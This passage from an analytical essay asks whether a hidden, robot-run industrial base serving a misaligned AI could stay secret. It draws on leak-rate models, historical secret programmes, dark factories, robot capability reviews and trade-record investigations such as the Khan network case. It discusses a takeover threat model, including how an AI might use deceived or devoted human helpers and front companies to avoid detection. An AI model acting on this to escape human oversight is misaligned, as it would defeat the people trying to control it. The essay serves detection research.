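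Three cases would be too few even without these problems. One waiting time is weak evidence about a rate, and a secret that leaks after six years is statistically compatible with an annual risk anywhere from 0.4 to 60 per cent. Robbins made this point in a thread in the journal's comment section, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016). The handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that having three estimates was better than having none, as was the case before. Grimes evidently stood by his value, because he used it again in 2021 to argue against conspiracy theories about COVID-19.

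Hagen also disputes the length of the Tuskegee case. Grimes counted from 1947, when penicillin had become an effective treatment and withholding it was plainly wrong. But doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932, so Hagen argues that the secret lasted 40 years. That would lower p for this case to about 2.6 in a million. Hagen also concludes from this that no mathematics can justify dismissing a claim that several thousand people kept a secret for decades. Grimes's formula is consistent with that conclusion, since with 6,700 people and his lowest rate it gives a one in three chance of staying secret for 40 years.

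A more damaging objection is that Grimes assumes any leak exposes the conspiracy, when some leaks have changed little. Hagen recounts that the AT&T technician Mark Klein described the NSA's access to his company's network in 2006, and that two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm years before Snowden, with little effect. Snowden had documents to support his claims. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals throughout the study, and a group of Black professionals sent an editorial denouncing it to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* without result. Grimes's p therefore measures how often somebody talks, has proof and finds an audience willing to act, which must be much rarer than somebody merely talking.

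The formula also ignores differences between people. Suppose that 30,000 people work at a base and the chance of a leak over ten years is still 68 per cent, but all of the risk comes from the 300 who understand the base's purpose. Replacing the other 29,700 workers with robots would not reduce that chance. People do not act independently either. Hussein Kamel's flight from Iraq prompted confessions from colleagues who had lied for years, and a harsh punishment can silence a whole department. When leaks cluster like this, more secrets never leak than the formula predicts for the same average number of leaks.

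The formula also has a mathematical flaw, though it matters little for a workforce of this size. It uses φ, a probability that cannot exceed one, as the number of leaks per year. Even a million careless people would therefore produce at most one fatal leak a year on average, and the chance of exposure within the first year could never exceed 63 per cent. The ceiling also depends on the unit of time. In 2016 Grimes worked in years and found that a plot by 714,000 employees of drug companies would take 3.17 years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, worked in weeks and found that a similar plot by 886,640 employees would take only 45 weeks. The larger number of people explains very little of the difference. Using pN directly as the yearly rate avoids the problem and raises the chance of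 exposure for 30,000 people over ten years from 68 to 71 per cent.

None of the critics disputes that larger conspiracies are more likely to be exposed. Hagen accepts that this is true, other things being equal, and Robbins thinks the conclusion about very large plots makes sense but was already obvious.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a good test because it was a secret industry, with factories and towns as well as laboratories. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found in a once-secret personnel report that employment peaked at 125,310 in the summer of 1944. He estimates that about 485,000 people, roughly one American in 250, had worked on the project by August 1945. The total is much higher than the peak because turnover was high. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, an average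 of 20 per cent of construction workers left every month.

Grimes's lowest leak rate gives the Manhattan Project a 70 per cent chance of exposure over three years at its peak workforce. Yet most Americans were astonished when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima, and Germany and Japan do not seem to have learned any useful details of the project.

Workers on the Manhattan Project did leak. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), the Army's official history records over 1,500 investigations of loose talk and other leaks since September 1943, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Spread over the peak workforce for two years, the leaks come to about six per thousand workers per year. That is more than a thousand times Grimes's rate, and the security officers must have missed some. The figures support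 Robbins's objection that people are less discreet than Grimes supposes. They also suggest that only a tiny fraction of gossip exposes anything.

In March 1944 John Raper, a columnist for the *Cleveland Press*, came across Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, while on holiday in New Mexico. His article, which Wellerstein reprints on his blog Restricted Data, was headlined "Forbidden City" and described a mystery town run by a "2nd Einstein". Wellerstein believes that by then the Army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an open secret in Washington. None of this exposed the project, because readers could not check the story and had no particular reason to try.

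Soviet intelligence had a reason to seek the secrets, and it had sources inside the project. In the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, the historian discusses several of them, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs and the machinist David Greenglass, both at Los Alamos. Wellerstein puts civilian employment at Los Alamos and its related sites at a couple of thousand at most. If soldiers and visiting scientists brought the total to 5,000, two spies in about two years would mean one spy per 5,000 people per year. That is around fifty times Grimes's lowest figure, and these two were not the only spies. The estimate is crude, and Fuchs had begun passing secrets before he reached New Mexico. Still, it suggests that a leak rate well above Grimes's is realistic where a capable intelligence service is looking for people willing to help.

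The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (2023) describes two such spies: Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project, and Arthur Adams, a Soviet military intelligence officer living illegally in the United States. American officials worried that arrests would publicise the project, and nobody ever stood trial. The Soviet Union did not announce what it knew either, so the project stayed secret from the public even though a foreign power had learned of it. Grimes's formula does not distinguish between discovery by the public and discovery by a foreign power. For a hidden AI base, discovery by one government able to act on the information would be enough to make the concealment fail.

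### Two secrets in closed societies

China's 816 plant is a harder case for the formula. In 1966, after its break with the Soviet Union, the government began digging a plant to produce material for nuclear weapons inside a mountain near Fuling, in what is now Chongqing. More than 60,000 army engineers worked on it over 17 years, digging over 20 kilometres of tunnels. The government cancelled the plant in 1984, when it was nearly complete, declassified it in 2002 and opened it to tourists in 2010.

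At Grimes's lowest rate, 60,000 people would have had about one chance in 2,500 of keeping this secret for the 36 years from 1966 to 2002, and about one in 50 of keeping it for the 18 years up to the cancellation. The real odds were probably better, because the soldiers did not all serve at once and many may not have known what the tunnels were for. The plant's reputation for decades of secrecy shows only that the Chinese public did not know about it. An American or Soviet agency that found the plant would have had no reason to tell them.

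Biopreparat, the Soviet germ-weapons network, operated for about 15 years before its first senior defector reached the West. Grimes's formula gives an 82 per cent chance of exposure in that time using Smithson's count of 30,000 people, 94 per cent using Davis's 50,000, and 86 per cent using an intermediate figure of 35,000. With 35,000 people, the secret had about one chance in seven of lasting that long, so its survival is only mild evidence against the formula. Treating Biopreparat as Grimes treated PRISM, with 35,000 people and an even chance of exposure after 15 years, would put p at about 1.4 in a million, a third of his lowest value.

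Grimes called that value an extreme lower bound, and the true rate in these two countries may have been even lower. But the 816 plant is well known because it stayed hidden for so long, so its bias is opposite to that of Grimes's sample. Secret industries in closed societies may have had leak rates anywhere from well under one in a million to many times that.

### What secrecy measures do to the leak rate

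Much of this spread makes sense if one breaks p into its parts. A worker exposes a secret only if he knows something damaging, he tells an outsider, and the outsider believes him and acts. The leak rate is roughly the product of these three chances, so if two of them each rise tenfold, it rises a hundredfold.

Compartmentalisation, or telling people only what their job requires, mainly reduces what each worker knows. American science committees were demanding it before the Army took over atomic research, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Most of the project's workers did not know what it would produce, according to the Nuclear Museum. Compartmentalisation protects a programme's purpose much better than its existence or scale. A carpenter at Hanford could not have told anyone about plutonium, but he knew that the government was putting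 up enormous buildings in the desert. The N in the formula therefore differs for each fact, and for a misaligned AI's purpose it might be zero.

Isolating workers makes it harder for them to find an outsider to tell. The Soviet Union could hold Biopreparat's staff in closed cities for years, but workers at Hanford could resign. Many did, some complaining of the working and living conditions. An employer in a free country who keeps people in a remote camp may end up with a steady flow of disgruntled former employees.

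Fear discourages deliberate disclosure but does much less to prevent mistakes. The National Counterintelligence Center attributes most of the Manhattan Project's leaks to carelessness or ignorance. Fear can also backfire. Grimes argues that if a conspiracy got rid of some of its own members, panic would spread among the rest. If each survivor's leak rate rises as fast as the membership falls, the total risk stays the same.

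The Army's official history attributes the workers' silence largely to patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front, rather than to fear. A misaligned AI could not count on either motive. It might pay its helpers to stay silent or keep them ignorant, but a helper who discovered what he was working for would have an unusually strong motive to report it. However, he would need to persuade others, and his account might sound absurd to anyone who had not already considered the possibility.

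Investigators can change the same three chances in their favour. Rewards and asylum make people more willing to talk, and an agency that already suspects a hidden base is more likely to take a strange report seriously. Someone who collected and compared the 1,500 Manhattan leaks would have learned far more than any person who happened to hear one of them.

### Workers who have left

A robot-run base might need thousands of people to build it and very few afterwards, so N would change over time. Grimes's original paper dealt with this badly. He put the current number of people into the formula for a constant workforce, which produced curves that rose and then fell. In one example, the chance that a secret had come out peaked at 38 per cent after 29 years and then declined as the conspirators died. The reader nmrqip pointed out that this was like dead patients coming back to life, since a secret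 that has come out cannot become secret again. Grimes agreed the same morning. The corrected formula adds up the risk from each moment:

L = 1 − exp(−∫φ(s) ds), with the integral running from 0 to t

Deaths among the plotters make little difference over a decade. By Grimes's corrected figures, a one-off plot by 40-year-olds can involve about 1,328 people before the chance of exposure within ten years reaches 5 per cent. If the plotters replaced everyone who died, the limit would be 1,257.

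Leaving a job reduces the risk of a leak even less than dying does, because a former worker can still talk. Suppose 5,000 people spend two years building a base and then hand it over to robots. At Grimes's lowest rate, the chance of exposure would be 4 per cent if the risk ended when they left. If they can still describe what they built, the chance is 18 per cent over ten years from the start of construction. A permanent staff of 100 would add only about 0.4 per cent over the same period, so using people to build the base could add much more risk than keeping a few of them on afterwards.

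## How close could such a base come to needing no people?

Some factories already run for days with nobody on the shop floor, but people still build, supply and repair them. The number of possible insiders at an automated industrial base would therefore change over its life, and would also depend on how soon robots can do the awkward jobs that factories now leave to people.

### Factories that run in the dark

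A "dark" or "lights-out" factory needs no lighting because nobody works on the floor. The best-known one belongs to FANUC, a Japanese company that makes industrial robots. The computer scientist Toby Walsh writes in IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) that robots at FANUC's plant near Mount Fuji have assembled other robots since 2001 without lights, heat or human supervision. FANUC produces about 8,000 robots a month at its Japanese factories, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

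FANUC's own *Introduction of Factories* makes the more modest claim that its machining shops can run unmanned for long hours, including nights and weekends, which implies that people are there for some of the working week. Elsewhere workers and robots assemble heavy parts together. Shinichi Tanzawa, the head of FANUC Europe, said in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021) that some of the plants had only a handful of people at work. He said most of the factory staff were engineers, who got an alarm on their phones when something went wrong. An engineering article, *Direct input and output system*, describes a FANUC system for manufacturing unattended for 720 hours, or 30 days, which is possible only if the materials are already in the building.

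The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi opened a newer example in Beijing in 2024. It cost 2.4 billion yuan (about $340 million) and can make 10 million phones a year. Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, claimed that "100% of the key processes are automated", according to New Atlas. But SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* reports that 81 per cent of the whole line is automated and that people still supervise and maintain it. *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026) adds that workers load components into the machines that fill the circuit boards, and that they move finished phones to the packaging equipment.

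*Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes an unmanned line at the appliance maker TCL that makes an air conditioner every seven seconds. A 480-metre assembly line at Gree, a rival, once needed more than 70 people and now needs 20.

Heavy industry is moving the same way. The Xinhua report *探访“黑灯工厂”* ("A visit to the dark factories"; 武 and 洪, 2026) describes an ore-processing plant where robots inspect and clean around two large mills, while staff run the whole process from a control centre two kilometres away. Walsh reports for IMD that automation has cut the usual crew at an oil well from 20 to five.

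A capable AI could probably take over the control centre first, because that work is already done on screens. Clearing a jammed mill would be harder. Manufacturing Business Technology's *The Tech Enabling China's 'Dark Factories'* includes maintenance and fault-finding among the jobs that still need human experts. Experts also make better intelligence sources than the workers whom robots replace, because a maintenance engineer goes all over a plant and has to understand what it does, whereas a packer may see only boxes. Cutting a workforce from 70 to 20 may therefore remove much less than 70 per cent of what the workers could reveal.

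### What robots could do in 2026

Most factory robots repeat fixed movements, but a robot that repairs machines or wires a new building must handle unfamiliar situations. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, rates robots on 14 tasks, on a scale from early research to commercial use.

Robots that pick up and place varied goods in warehouses are in commercial use, with reliability above 99 per cent. Robots also navigate well, and thousands of driverless lorries haul ore at remote mines. But no robot has attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer, where space is tight and the view is poor. Robots have done only parts of the work of assembling flat-pack furniture, and in the demonstration that came closest to full assembly, a person drove in all the screws.

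Rivière and Denain conclude that the main obstacle is "transfer", the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one setting. Robots are also typically three to ten times slower than people, though they can work longer hours. A robot at a quarter of human speed does as much in 20 hours as a person does in five. A hidden base with slow robots would grow slowly, but it would have to call someone in if its robots could not handle an unfamiliar fault.

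Even a highly reliable robot sometimes needs human help. One that handles 5,000 items a day and fails on one in a thousand needs help five times a day. Amazon's warehouse arm, which the review describes, calls for a person when it cannot handle an item. The base would need no people if a second robot could always step in, but that robot would need the ability to transfer skills to new situations, which most robots lack.

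Forecasts of robot dexterity have sometimes been too cautious. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of difficult manual tasks says he "wildly underestimated" what robots with cameras and simple grippers could do. He had expected using a key to require a sense of force, but the company Physical Intelligence trained robots to do it by sight. However, Rivière and Denain report that the company's robots succeeded only about 52 per cent of the time across these tasks and were about five times slower than a person at using the key.

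In *Claude plays robotics*, a later study published by the AI company Anthropic in July, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested whether several general-purpose language models could operate simulated and real robots. When the models directed a robot arm movement by movement in simulated kitchen tasks, the best succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time. No model got a collapsed humanoid robot to stand up. Controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models managed fewer than one every two seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model worked out its next move.

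The models did much better when they supervised separate software already trained to move the robot, and newer models generally did better. An AI running a base would therefore not need to learn to move every joint if it could get robots with good control software. Coefficient Giving, which funds research on AI risk, considers a lack of data the main constraint on such software and expects that the shortage could ease quickly as companies deploy more robots.

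For now, robots are weakest where their surroundings vary. Stanford's AI Index found that they fail about 88 per cent of household tasks (reported in Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*). Industrial plants differ from homes, but repair work in them poses the same difficulty because the next fault may be unlike the last.

### Will the last human jobs disappear?

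In Asterisk, Cotra and Lee debate how long such jobs will last. Cotra expects self-sufficient AI within about ten years, whereas Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and the chance of it never arriving at 10 to 20 per cent.

Lee bases his caution partly on his reporting about robots. Six years before the debate, he wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere, but by the time of the debate they still had not. He thinks that human hands are far better than robot hands and that repair costs matter as much as skill. A humanoid whose elbow motor wears out after a week is of little commercial use. Even once a good prototype exists, he would expect hundreds of millions of cheap, durable robots to take another 10 to 20 years.

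His other main reason is tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details about particular machines, such as which settings prevent a certain fault.

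Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge before then, because automating chip production will be profitable. More capable systems could also read textbooks, do a new job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She suspects that robots are held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies, so general progress in AI would make existing robots more useful. She also says a very intelligent AI might bypass human-like robots by designing small self-copying machines based on biology. Lee does not rule that out but thinks it could take decades.

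Some evidence counts against the trial-and-error part of Cotra's reply. In July 2026 the research group behind the robot review introduced a test built around a complex board game, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that AI systems struggled to learn from experience in it. But a board game is a poor substitute for a chip factory, and the result doesn't affect her point that companies will pay to train machines on the workers' knowledge.

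Cotra and Lee are closer on a weaker milestone that Cotra suggests, an AI population that depends on a limited number of unskilled people, who wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI can direct them. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands of people would be enough, while Lee expects tens of millions, because the work is spread across the world. For example, a mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile for the 1 per cent of the job that its robots cannot do.

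These figures are for an entire economy that supports AI. A hidden base that bought its chips and motors could leave most of that work to ordinary companies, whose employees would never have heard of it. The base would then have far fewer insiders, but its suppliers would have records of its purchases. Tacit knowledge would be harder to do without. If only a few engineers know how to restart a certain furnace, the base must either let one of them in or describe the fault to him in detail.

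If Lee is right, the base would have human insiders for decades. If Cotra is right, it might have hardly any by the mid-2030s, but legitimate factories might also run without people by then, so investigators would have lost human sources there too.

### The people at each stage of a base's life

A base could need thousands of people one year and a dozen the next. The table lists who might be involved at each stage if the base had to rely on people for the work that robots did poorly in 2026.

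| Stage | People likely to be involved | What they could know |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Landlords or sellers, lawyers, planning officials, neighbours | The location, the named owner, the stated purpose, the power and water requested |
| Construction | Labourers, drivers, electricians, surveyors, site engineers | The size, layout and power connections |
| Commissioning | Engineers from equipment makers, grid engineers, safety inspectors | What the machines are and how much they can produce |
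| Operation | A few technicians, delivery drivers, neighbours | Traffic, noise, working hours, what goes in and out |
| Repair | Specialist contractors | Which machines are in heavy use, and what has changed since the last visit |
| Expansion | The same people as in construction, unless robots can build | How fast the base is growing, and perhaps a change in what it makes |

Most of these people would learn that the site exists, and many could estimate its size, but few would learn its purpose. A planning official knows what the application claims, and a crane driver knows how heavy the loads were. An equipment engineer could infer more, because he can compare the machines with the product the owner says they will make. He might notice that a plant supposedly making pump parts has bought machine tools far more precise than pumps need.

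Construction probably accounts for most of the base's exposure to human defectors, partly because robots are bad at it. A factory can be arranged around its robots, but Rivière and Denain point out that the layout of a building site changes constantly. Robots on building sites mostly do single steps, such as demolition, bricklaying or surveying. The best four-legged robots operate for about two hours on a battery, and wheeled ones last longer but struggle on rough ground.

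Builders also far outnumber the permanent staff, and they can still talk after they leave. Suppose that 3,000 people build a base over two years and 50 then run it for eight. Over those ten years, the builders have 30,000 person-years in which to reveal the site, and the permanent staff have 400. Each permanent worker would have to be 75 times as likely as each builder to expose the site in a given year for the two groups to pose equal risks.

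A ratio of 75 seems high for the base's existence and scale, but it might be far too low for its purpose, because a builder who left before the machines arrived could know nothing about what they now produce. Builders' knowledge also goes out of date. They can draw the original layout, as the foreign labourers did at Peenemünde, but they cannot describe a hall that robots added later.

Not every base would have a large construction stage. An AI's human allies might acquire an existing factory, and former employees of the previous owner would then be the best sources on its layout. Robots might also eventually do the building. Coefficient Giving summarises an argument by Davidson and Hadshar that once AI and robots can replace most skilled labour, automated factories could build more factories. People might then build only the first site, and its builders could tell investigators nothing about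 the second.

Unlike everyone else in the table, neighbours are not chosen by the owner and cannot be sent away when the work is done, so they see the base at every stage. Even a plant without workers may need lorries, and people nearby could notice a busy road and an empty car park. But this combination is becoming less unusual. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 per cent of the world total, according to China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026). Most thinly staffed factories that neighbours report will be ordinary businesses.

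### Helpers who know they are working for an AI

Human helpers could do the jobs that robots cannot, and some might know whom they were serving. In the Asterisk debate, Cotra says that once AIs need only hundreds or thousands of people, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" becomes important in takeover scenarios. By defectors she means people who side with the AI against humanity. But any of these helpers could later turn against the AI and tell its opponents about the base.

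Recruiting such people may not be difficult. Coefficient Giving describes cases in which people came to believe an AI system was sentient, formed an emotional bond with it and tried to do what they thought it wanted. They acted on their own or in conversation with a chatbot, and none of them ran a factory. The cases show that people can become devoted to an AI, but not that their devotion would last through years of physical work or that they would have the skills to repair a generator.

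One knowing helper may be more useful to investigators than a thousand builders, because he can explain what the base is for, which satellite pictures and planning files don't show. Knowing helpers are also the most likely to have seen instructions from the AI, which would make their accounts easier to check. How likely a helper is to talk depends partly on why he helps. Someone acting under threat has a strong reason to escape but may fear for himself or his family. Someone working for money might sell the secret for more. A believer may stay loyal the longest but might tell friends about a cause he is proud of.

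Investigators may also dismiss a believer's true report. Someone who says that an AI loves him and has asked him to guard a factory will sound deluded, and in most cases he will be. Officials who receive many such reports may stop reading them carefully. Even Alibek had trouble persuading his American questioners. A believer would not have Alibek's rank, so his report would need an address, a photograph or a delivery note that somebody could check.

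Someone who knowingly helps also has a legal reason to keep quiet, because telling what he knows would mean confessing his own part. An offer of immunity could matter more to him than a reward.

### What deceived workers could report

An AI might avoid these risks by recruiting people who believe they work for an ordinary company. Like the former prisoners in Project Wringer, such workers can still report a good deal. An electrician can say how much power a hall was wired for, and a driver can say how often he delivered and whether he ever saw anyone. Once they doubt their employer, they have no reason to protect it, and because their own work was honest, they can describe it without incriminating anyone.

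Workers who have been deceived about a site's purpose don't know they have anything to report. A worker who thinks he is fitting pipes at a battery factory will not contact an intelligence service. Investigators would usually have to find him and ask, so they would already have to suspect the site. Deceived workers would therefore mostly help explain a site that satellites or records had drawn attention to, and would seldom reveal an unknown one.

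Some might become suspicious by themselves. Several oddities would be visible from inside:

- Nobody has met the owner or the senior managers in person, although they answer messages at any hour.
- The plant has far more power, computing equipment or precision tools than its stated product requires.
- Goods leave, but no customer ever visits or complains.
- Managers give expert instructions about a dozen trades, yet no engineers seem to work for the company.
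- The owner keeps spending on a business that has no evident way of making money.

Each of these oddities has innocent explanations. Remote managers are common, start-ups lose money for years, and many firms use AI to write instructions. A dark factory looks strange to anyone used to ordinary ones because it is laid out for machines and lacks the usual walkways and lighting. One oddity would rarely justify an investigation, but the case would be stronger if several workers from different contractors described the same missing owner.

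Deceived people can also work out the truth over time. Pasechnik did, but as a director he saw enough of his organisation to understand it. A contractor who spends three days replacing a pump has little chance of doing the same, though a technician who returns every month for years has a much better chance.

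## What would purchases and shipments still reveal?

Unless a base makes everything it needs, it has to buy from companies whose staff and records it does not control. When it orders a transformer, the manufacturer keeps an invoice, a bank moves the money, a shipping line carries the crate and a customs office logs its arrival. Replacing the base's own workers with robots changes none of this. Investigators have used such records to find secret nuclear buyers, although human agents were mainly responsible for the most famous success.

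### How investigators work from trade

A large purchase leaves several kinds of evidence, and the buyer holds only some of it:

- Customs records and bills of lading (a carrier's receipts for cargo) give the sender, the receiver and a short description of the goods.
- Company registers give a firm's directors and address, and in some countries its owners.
- Payment records link a buyer to whoever provides its money.
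- Export licences oblige the seller of sensitive goods to tell its government who will use them and for what.
- Ship-tracking data show where a vessel stopped on its way.
- Suppliers sometimes report odd orders, such as one from a customer who cannot explain what a costly machine is for.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests using customs and payment records to look for undeclared data centres. If a region suddenly imported far more AI chips than its declared sites could use, investigators would have reason to look there. The paper cites the American system under which banks report suspicious transactions to the government as a precedent for using payment records. In the early 2010s, one bank's report led investigators to an international bribery scheme, and the authorities seized over $100 million.

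One record rarely reveals much, so investigators combine several. Suppose that in the same year one small company imports transformers, another imports machine tools and a third imports several hundred electric motors. Each order looks normal for a firm of its kind. But the company register lists all three at the same address, bank records show that their money came from one account abroad, and delivery notes show that lorries took all three cargoes to the same valley. The investigator has found a single buyer, who is equipping something much larger than any of the three firms claims to own. The firms are front companies, which buy or own things for someone who wants to stay unnamed.

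Much of the work is recognising when two records refer to the same company. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) gives the example of a firm listed as "Big Technology Electronics Company" in one shipping record and "Big Tech Electric" in another. A computer can easily match only the first to the firm's registered name. The report comes from C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit trade, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. C4ADS alone held more than 800 million shipment records from ten providers, in different languages and formats.

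### The Khan network and the *BBC China*

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's work on enriching uranium, also ran a business selling the technology abroad. His main product was the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates the kind of uranium used in bombs. According to openDemocracy, Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs but struggled to buy the parts on their own. In 1993 they returned to Khan's network for the machines themselves. He also sold to North Korea and, from the mid-1990s, to Libya.

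Libya's order was far larger than Iran's. Libya wanted a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges, and Khan had to buy or make about a million parts for it, according to *AQ Khan Redux*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI. He spread the work across several countries. Investigators who later inspected Libya's equipment traced it to about half a dozen main workshops, Dawn reports, and the network had chosen each workshop for the type of part it could make.

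The best known was in Malaysia, where one of Khan's associates, the Sri Lankan businessman Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, signed a contract with a company called Scomi Precision Engineering in 2001. He hired Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whose father had been dealing with Khan since the 1970s, to oversee production. Scomi's managers later said they had not known that the parts were for a nuclear programme or for Libya.

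In 2003 the factory sent its fourth consignment to Dubai, the network's hub. There the network relabelled the crates "used machinery" and moved them to a German-owned freighter, the *BBC China*. American and British intelligence knew what was on board. Soon after the ship left the Suez Canal, when it was less than two days from Libya, the German government and the shipping company helped the Americans divert it. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* reports that a US Navy vessel escorted it to port. Officials boarded it at Taranto in southern Italy in early October. They found thousands of centrifuge parts worth tens of millions of dollars, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand*.

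Libya announced in December that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme, and American officials told HeraldNet that the seizure had contributed to the decision. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that the seizure also led to a raid on another part of the network in Johannesburg, where the authorities found a system built to run 1,000 centrifuges. Once assembled in Libya, the equipment could have produced enough uranium for several bombs a year.

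### What agents contributed and what trade records contributed

Trade records seem to have contributed very little to finding the cargo, although the seizure is often described as a success for tracking purchases. The parts did not appear on the ship's manifest, and the label on the crates was false. An analyst who had only the paperwork would probably have let the ship pass.

Intelligence agencies had been watching Khan for years. By early 2000, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, they knew that he was discussing sales of nuclear technology and was at the centre of an international network. A press account republished by OODA Loop reports that the CIA had penetrated the Scomi factory and that spy satellites followed the shipment from Malaysia to Dubai. The NZ Herald reported that Tinner claimed in a Swiss documentary to have tipped off the Americans about the delivery.

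Some of the evidence for Tinner's role comes from people with a stake in it. Tinner was under investigation in Switzerland, so he had reason to present himself as an informant, and the CIA wanted credit for a victory. But the blog Arms Control Wonk (2006) quotes a German magazine's report that investigators had found papers in his files that made sense only if he had written them for an intelligence service. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2011), based partly on confidential documents, claims that the CIA paid the Tinner family huge sums.

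It is less clear when he began to help. Some reports date his work for the CIA to 2000 or 2001, while Swiss prosecutors date the formal relationship to 2003. Tinner has said he spoiled some centrifuge parts, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* notes that in March 2002 he was still pressing for good quality control. He and his family were making a lot of money from the work at the time.

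The American government also credited the Proliferation Security Initiative, a group of countries that had agreed to help one another intercept weapons cargoes. This may have made it easier to stop the ship, but intelligence officers first had to know which ship to stop. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, called intelligence "the key" to Libya's secret programmes, and Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, agrees.

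Trade documents were more useful after the seizure. Invoices from a metal supplier, Bikar Metal Asia, recorded sales to Tinner at Scomi, which helped researchers reconstruct how he had obtained his materials. Business Recorder reports that American and British intelligence missed another shipment the following March. Khan had also been selling for at least a decade before the seizure, despite many hints.

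Tinner worked at a supplier, thousands of miles from the customer, so the CIA could still have learned about the cargo from him if Libya had staffed its enrichment plant entirely with robots. People at suppliers can therefore still expose a base that has no human workers. But Tinner knew what he was making, while an engineer who sells pumps to a hidden base might not suspect anything.

### A trial with public trade data

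NTI and C4ADS spent two years testing whether analysts could, without agents, find unknown front companies using only trade records that anyone can buy or look up. They first searched for products on export-control lists, but this did not work well because the product categories in trade data are so broad that a search for nuclear equipment also returns a lot of ordinary machinery.

Looking at who traded with whom worked better. In a study of Pakistan's nuclear purchasing, C4ADS started with 55 Pakistani buyers that the American or Japanese government had already named. It used trade data to identify their foreign suppliers, then looked for other Pakistani companies that bought from the same suppliers. From about 36,000 shipments it identified 3,080 new companies, which analysts ranked by risk. During the research, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to at least six of the companies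 that C4ADS had rated particularly risky, adding them to its Entity List.

This work took many hours, so the project began using machine learning. One program looked for known buyers whose names appeared in unfamiliar forms, using clues such as the address, the goods and the trading partners. It found 12,000 shipments that an ordinary name search had missed, about doubling the total, and saved analysts some 200 hours. In one weekly batch, it flagged 46 of 6,179 shipments. An analyst checked them in about an hour and found two false alarms. The team published its findings on a lead from that batch within two days of the cargo's arrival.

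That program was poor at finding buyers nobody had named. To find them, the team used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. They trained it on shipments with no reported link to a weapons programme, so it learned to reconstruct normal trade. When they gave it all the shipments, it made its largest errors on the ones least like its training data. Analysts examined the shipments whose errors resembled those on known nuclear purchases. From 4.3 million rows, the method produced 50 leads, and the Commerce Department listed at least four of the companies during the project.

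One lead was a company about 30 minutes from a nuclear laboratory and enrichment plant. It had no visible business online or in company registers, but it had imported lathes, heat exchangers, valves, ball bearings and measuring instruments. Analysts had missed it because it had never traded with a known buyer. The American government later acted against two of its foreign suppliers.

These results are promising, but they do not show how often the method is right. Six companies out of 3,080 is about 0.2 per cent, and four leads out of 50 is 8 per cent. Some of the other companies may also have been buying for weapons programmes, and some were surely innocent. Arterburn and colleagues do not say what proportion of hidden buyers their methods missed, and they could hardly know. The government's listings also confirm the findings only imperfectly, because officials may already have known about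 the companies.

Searching for shared suppliers would also work less well for hidden AI bases, because the search starts with known offenders and there is no list of known AI bases. The autoencoder depends less on such a list, but the analysts still used known nuclear buyers to decide which anomalies mattered, and the purchases of a mine with a chip factory might look nothing like theirs. Customs data also omit purchases within a country, and governments may publish less in future. A two-year pilot cannot support NTI and C4ADS's suggestion that it may one day be impossible for a secret weapons programme to evade detection.

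### How much would a base have to buy?

The number of purchases investigators can find depends on the base's material closure, the share by mass of what it needs that it makes for itself. The idea comes from a 1980 NASA summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982). The study proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon to build copies of itself from lunar soil. Carrying supplies by rocket is very expensive, so the designers needed to know how little the factory could import.

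If a base adds G tonnes of plant and machinery in a year, and its closure is C, it must buy (1 − C) × G tonnes. Suppose that a base weighs 100,000 tonnes and doubles in a year. It then adds another 100,000 tonnes, and its purchases depend on closure as follows:

| Closure | Tonnes bought in the year | Containers, at 20 tonnes each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | 500 |
| 96% | 4,000 | 200 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 50 |
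| 99.9% | 100 | 5 |

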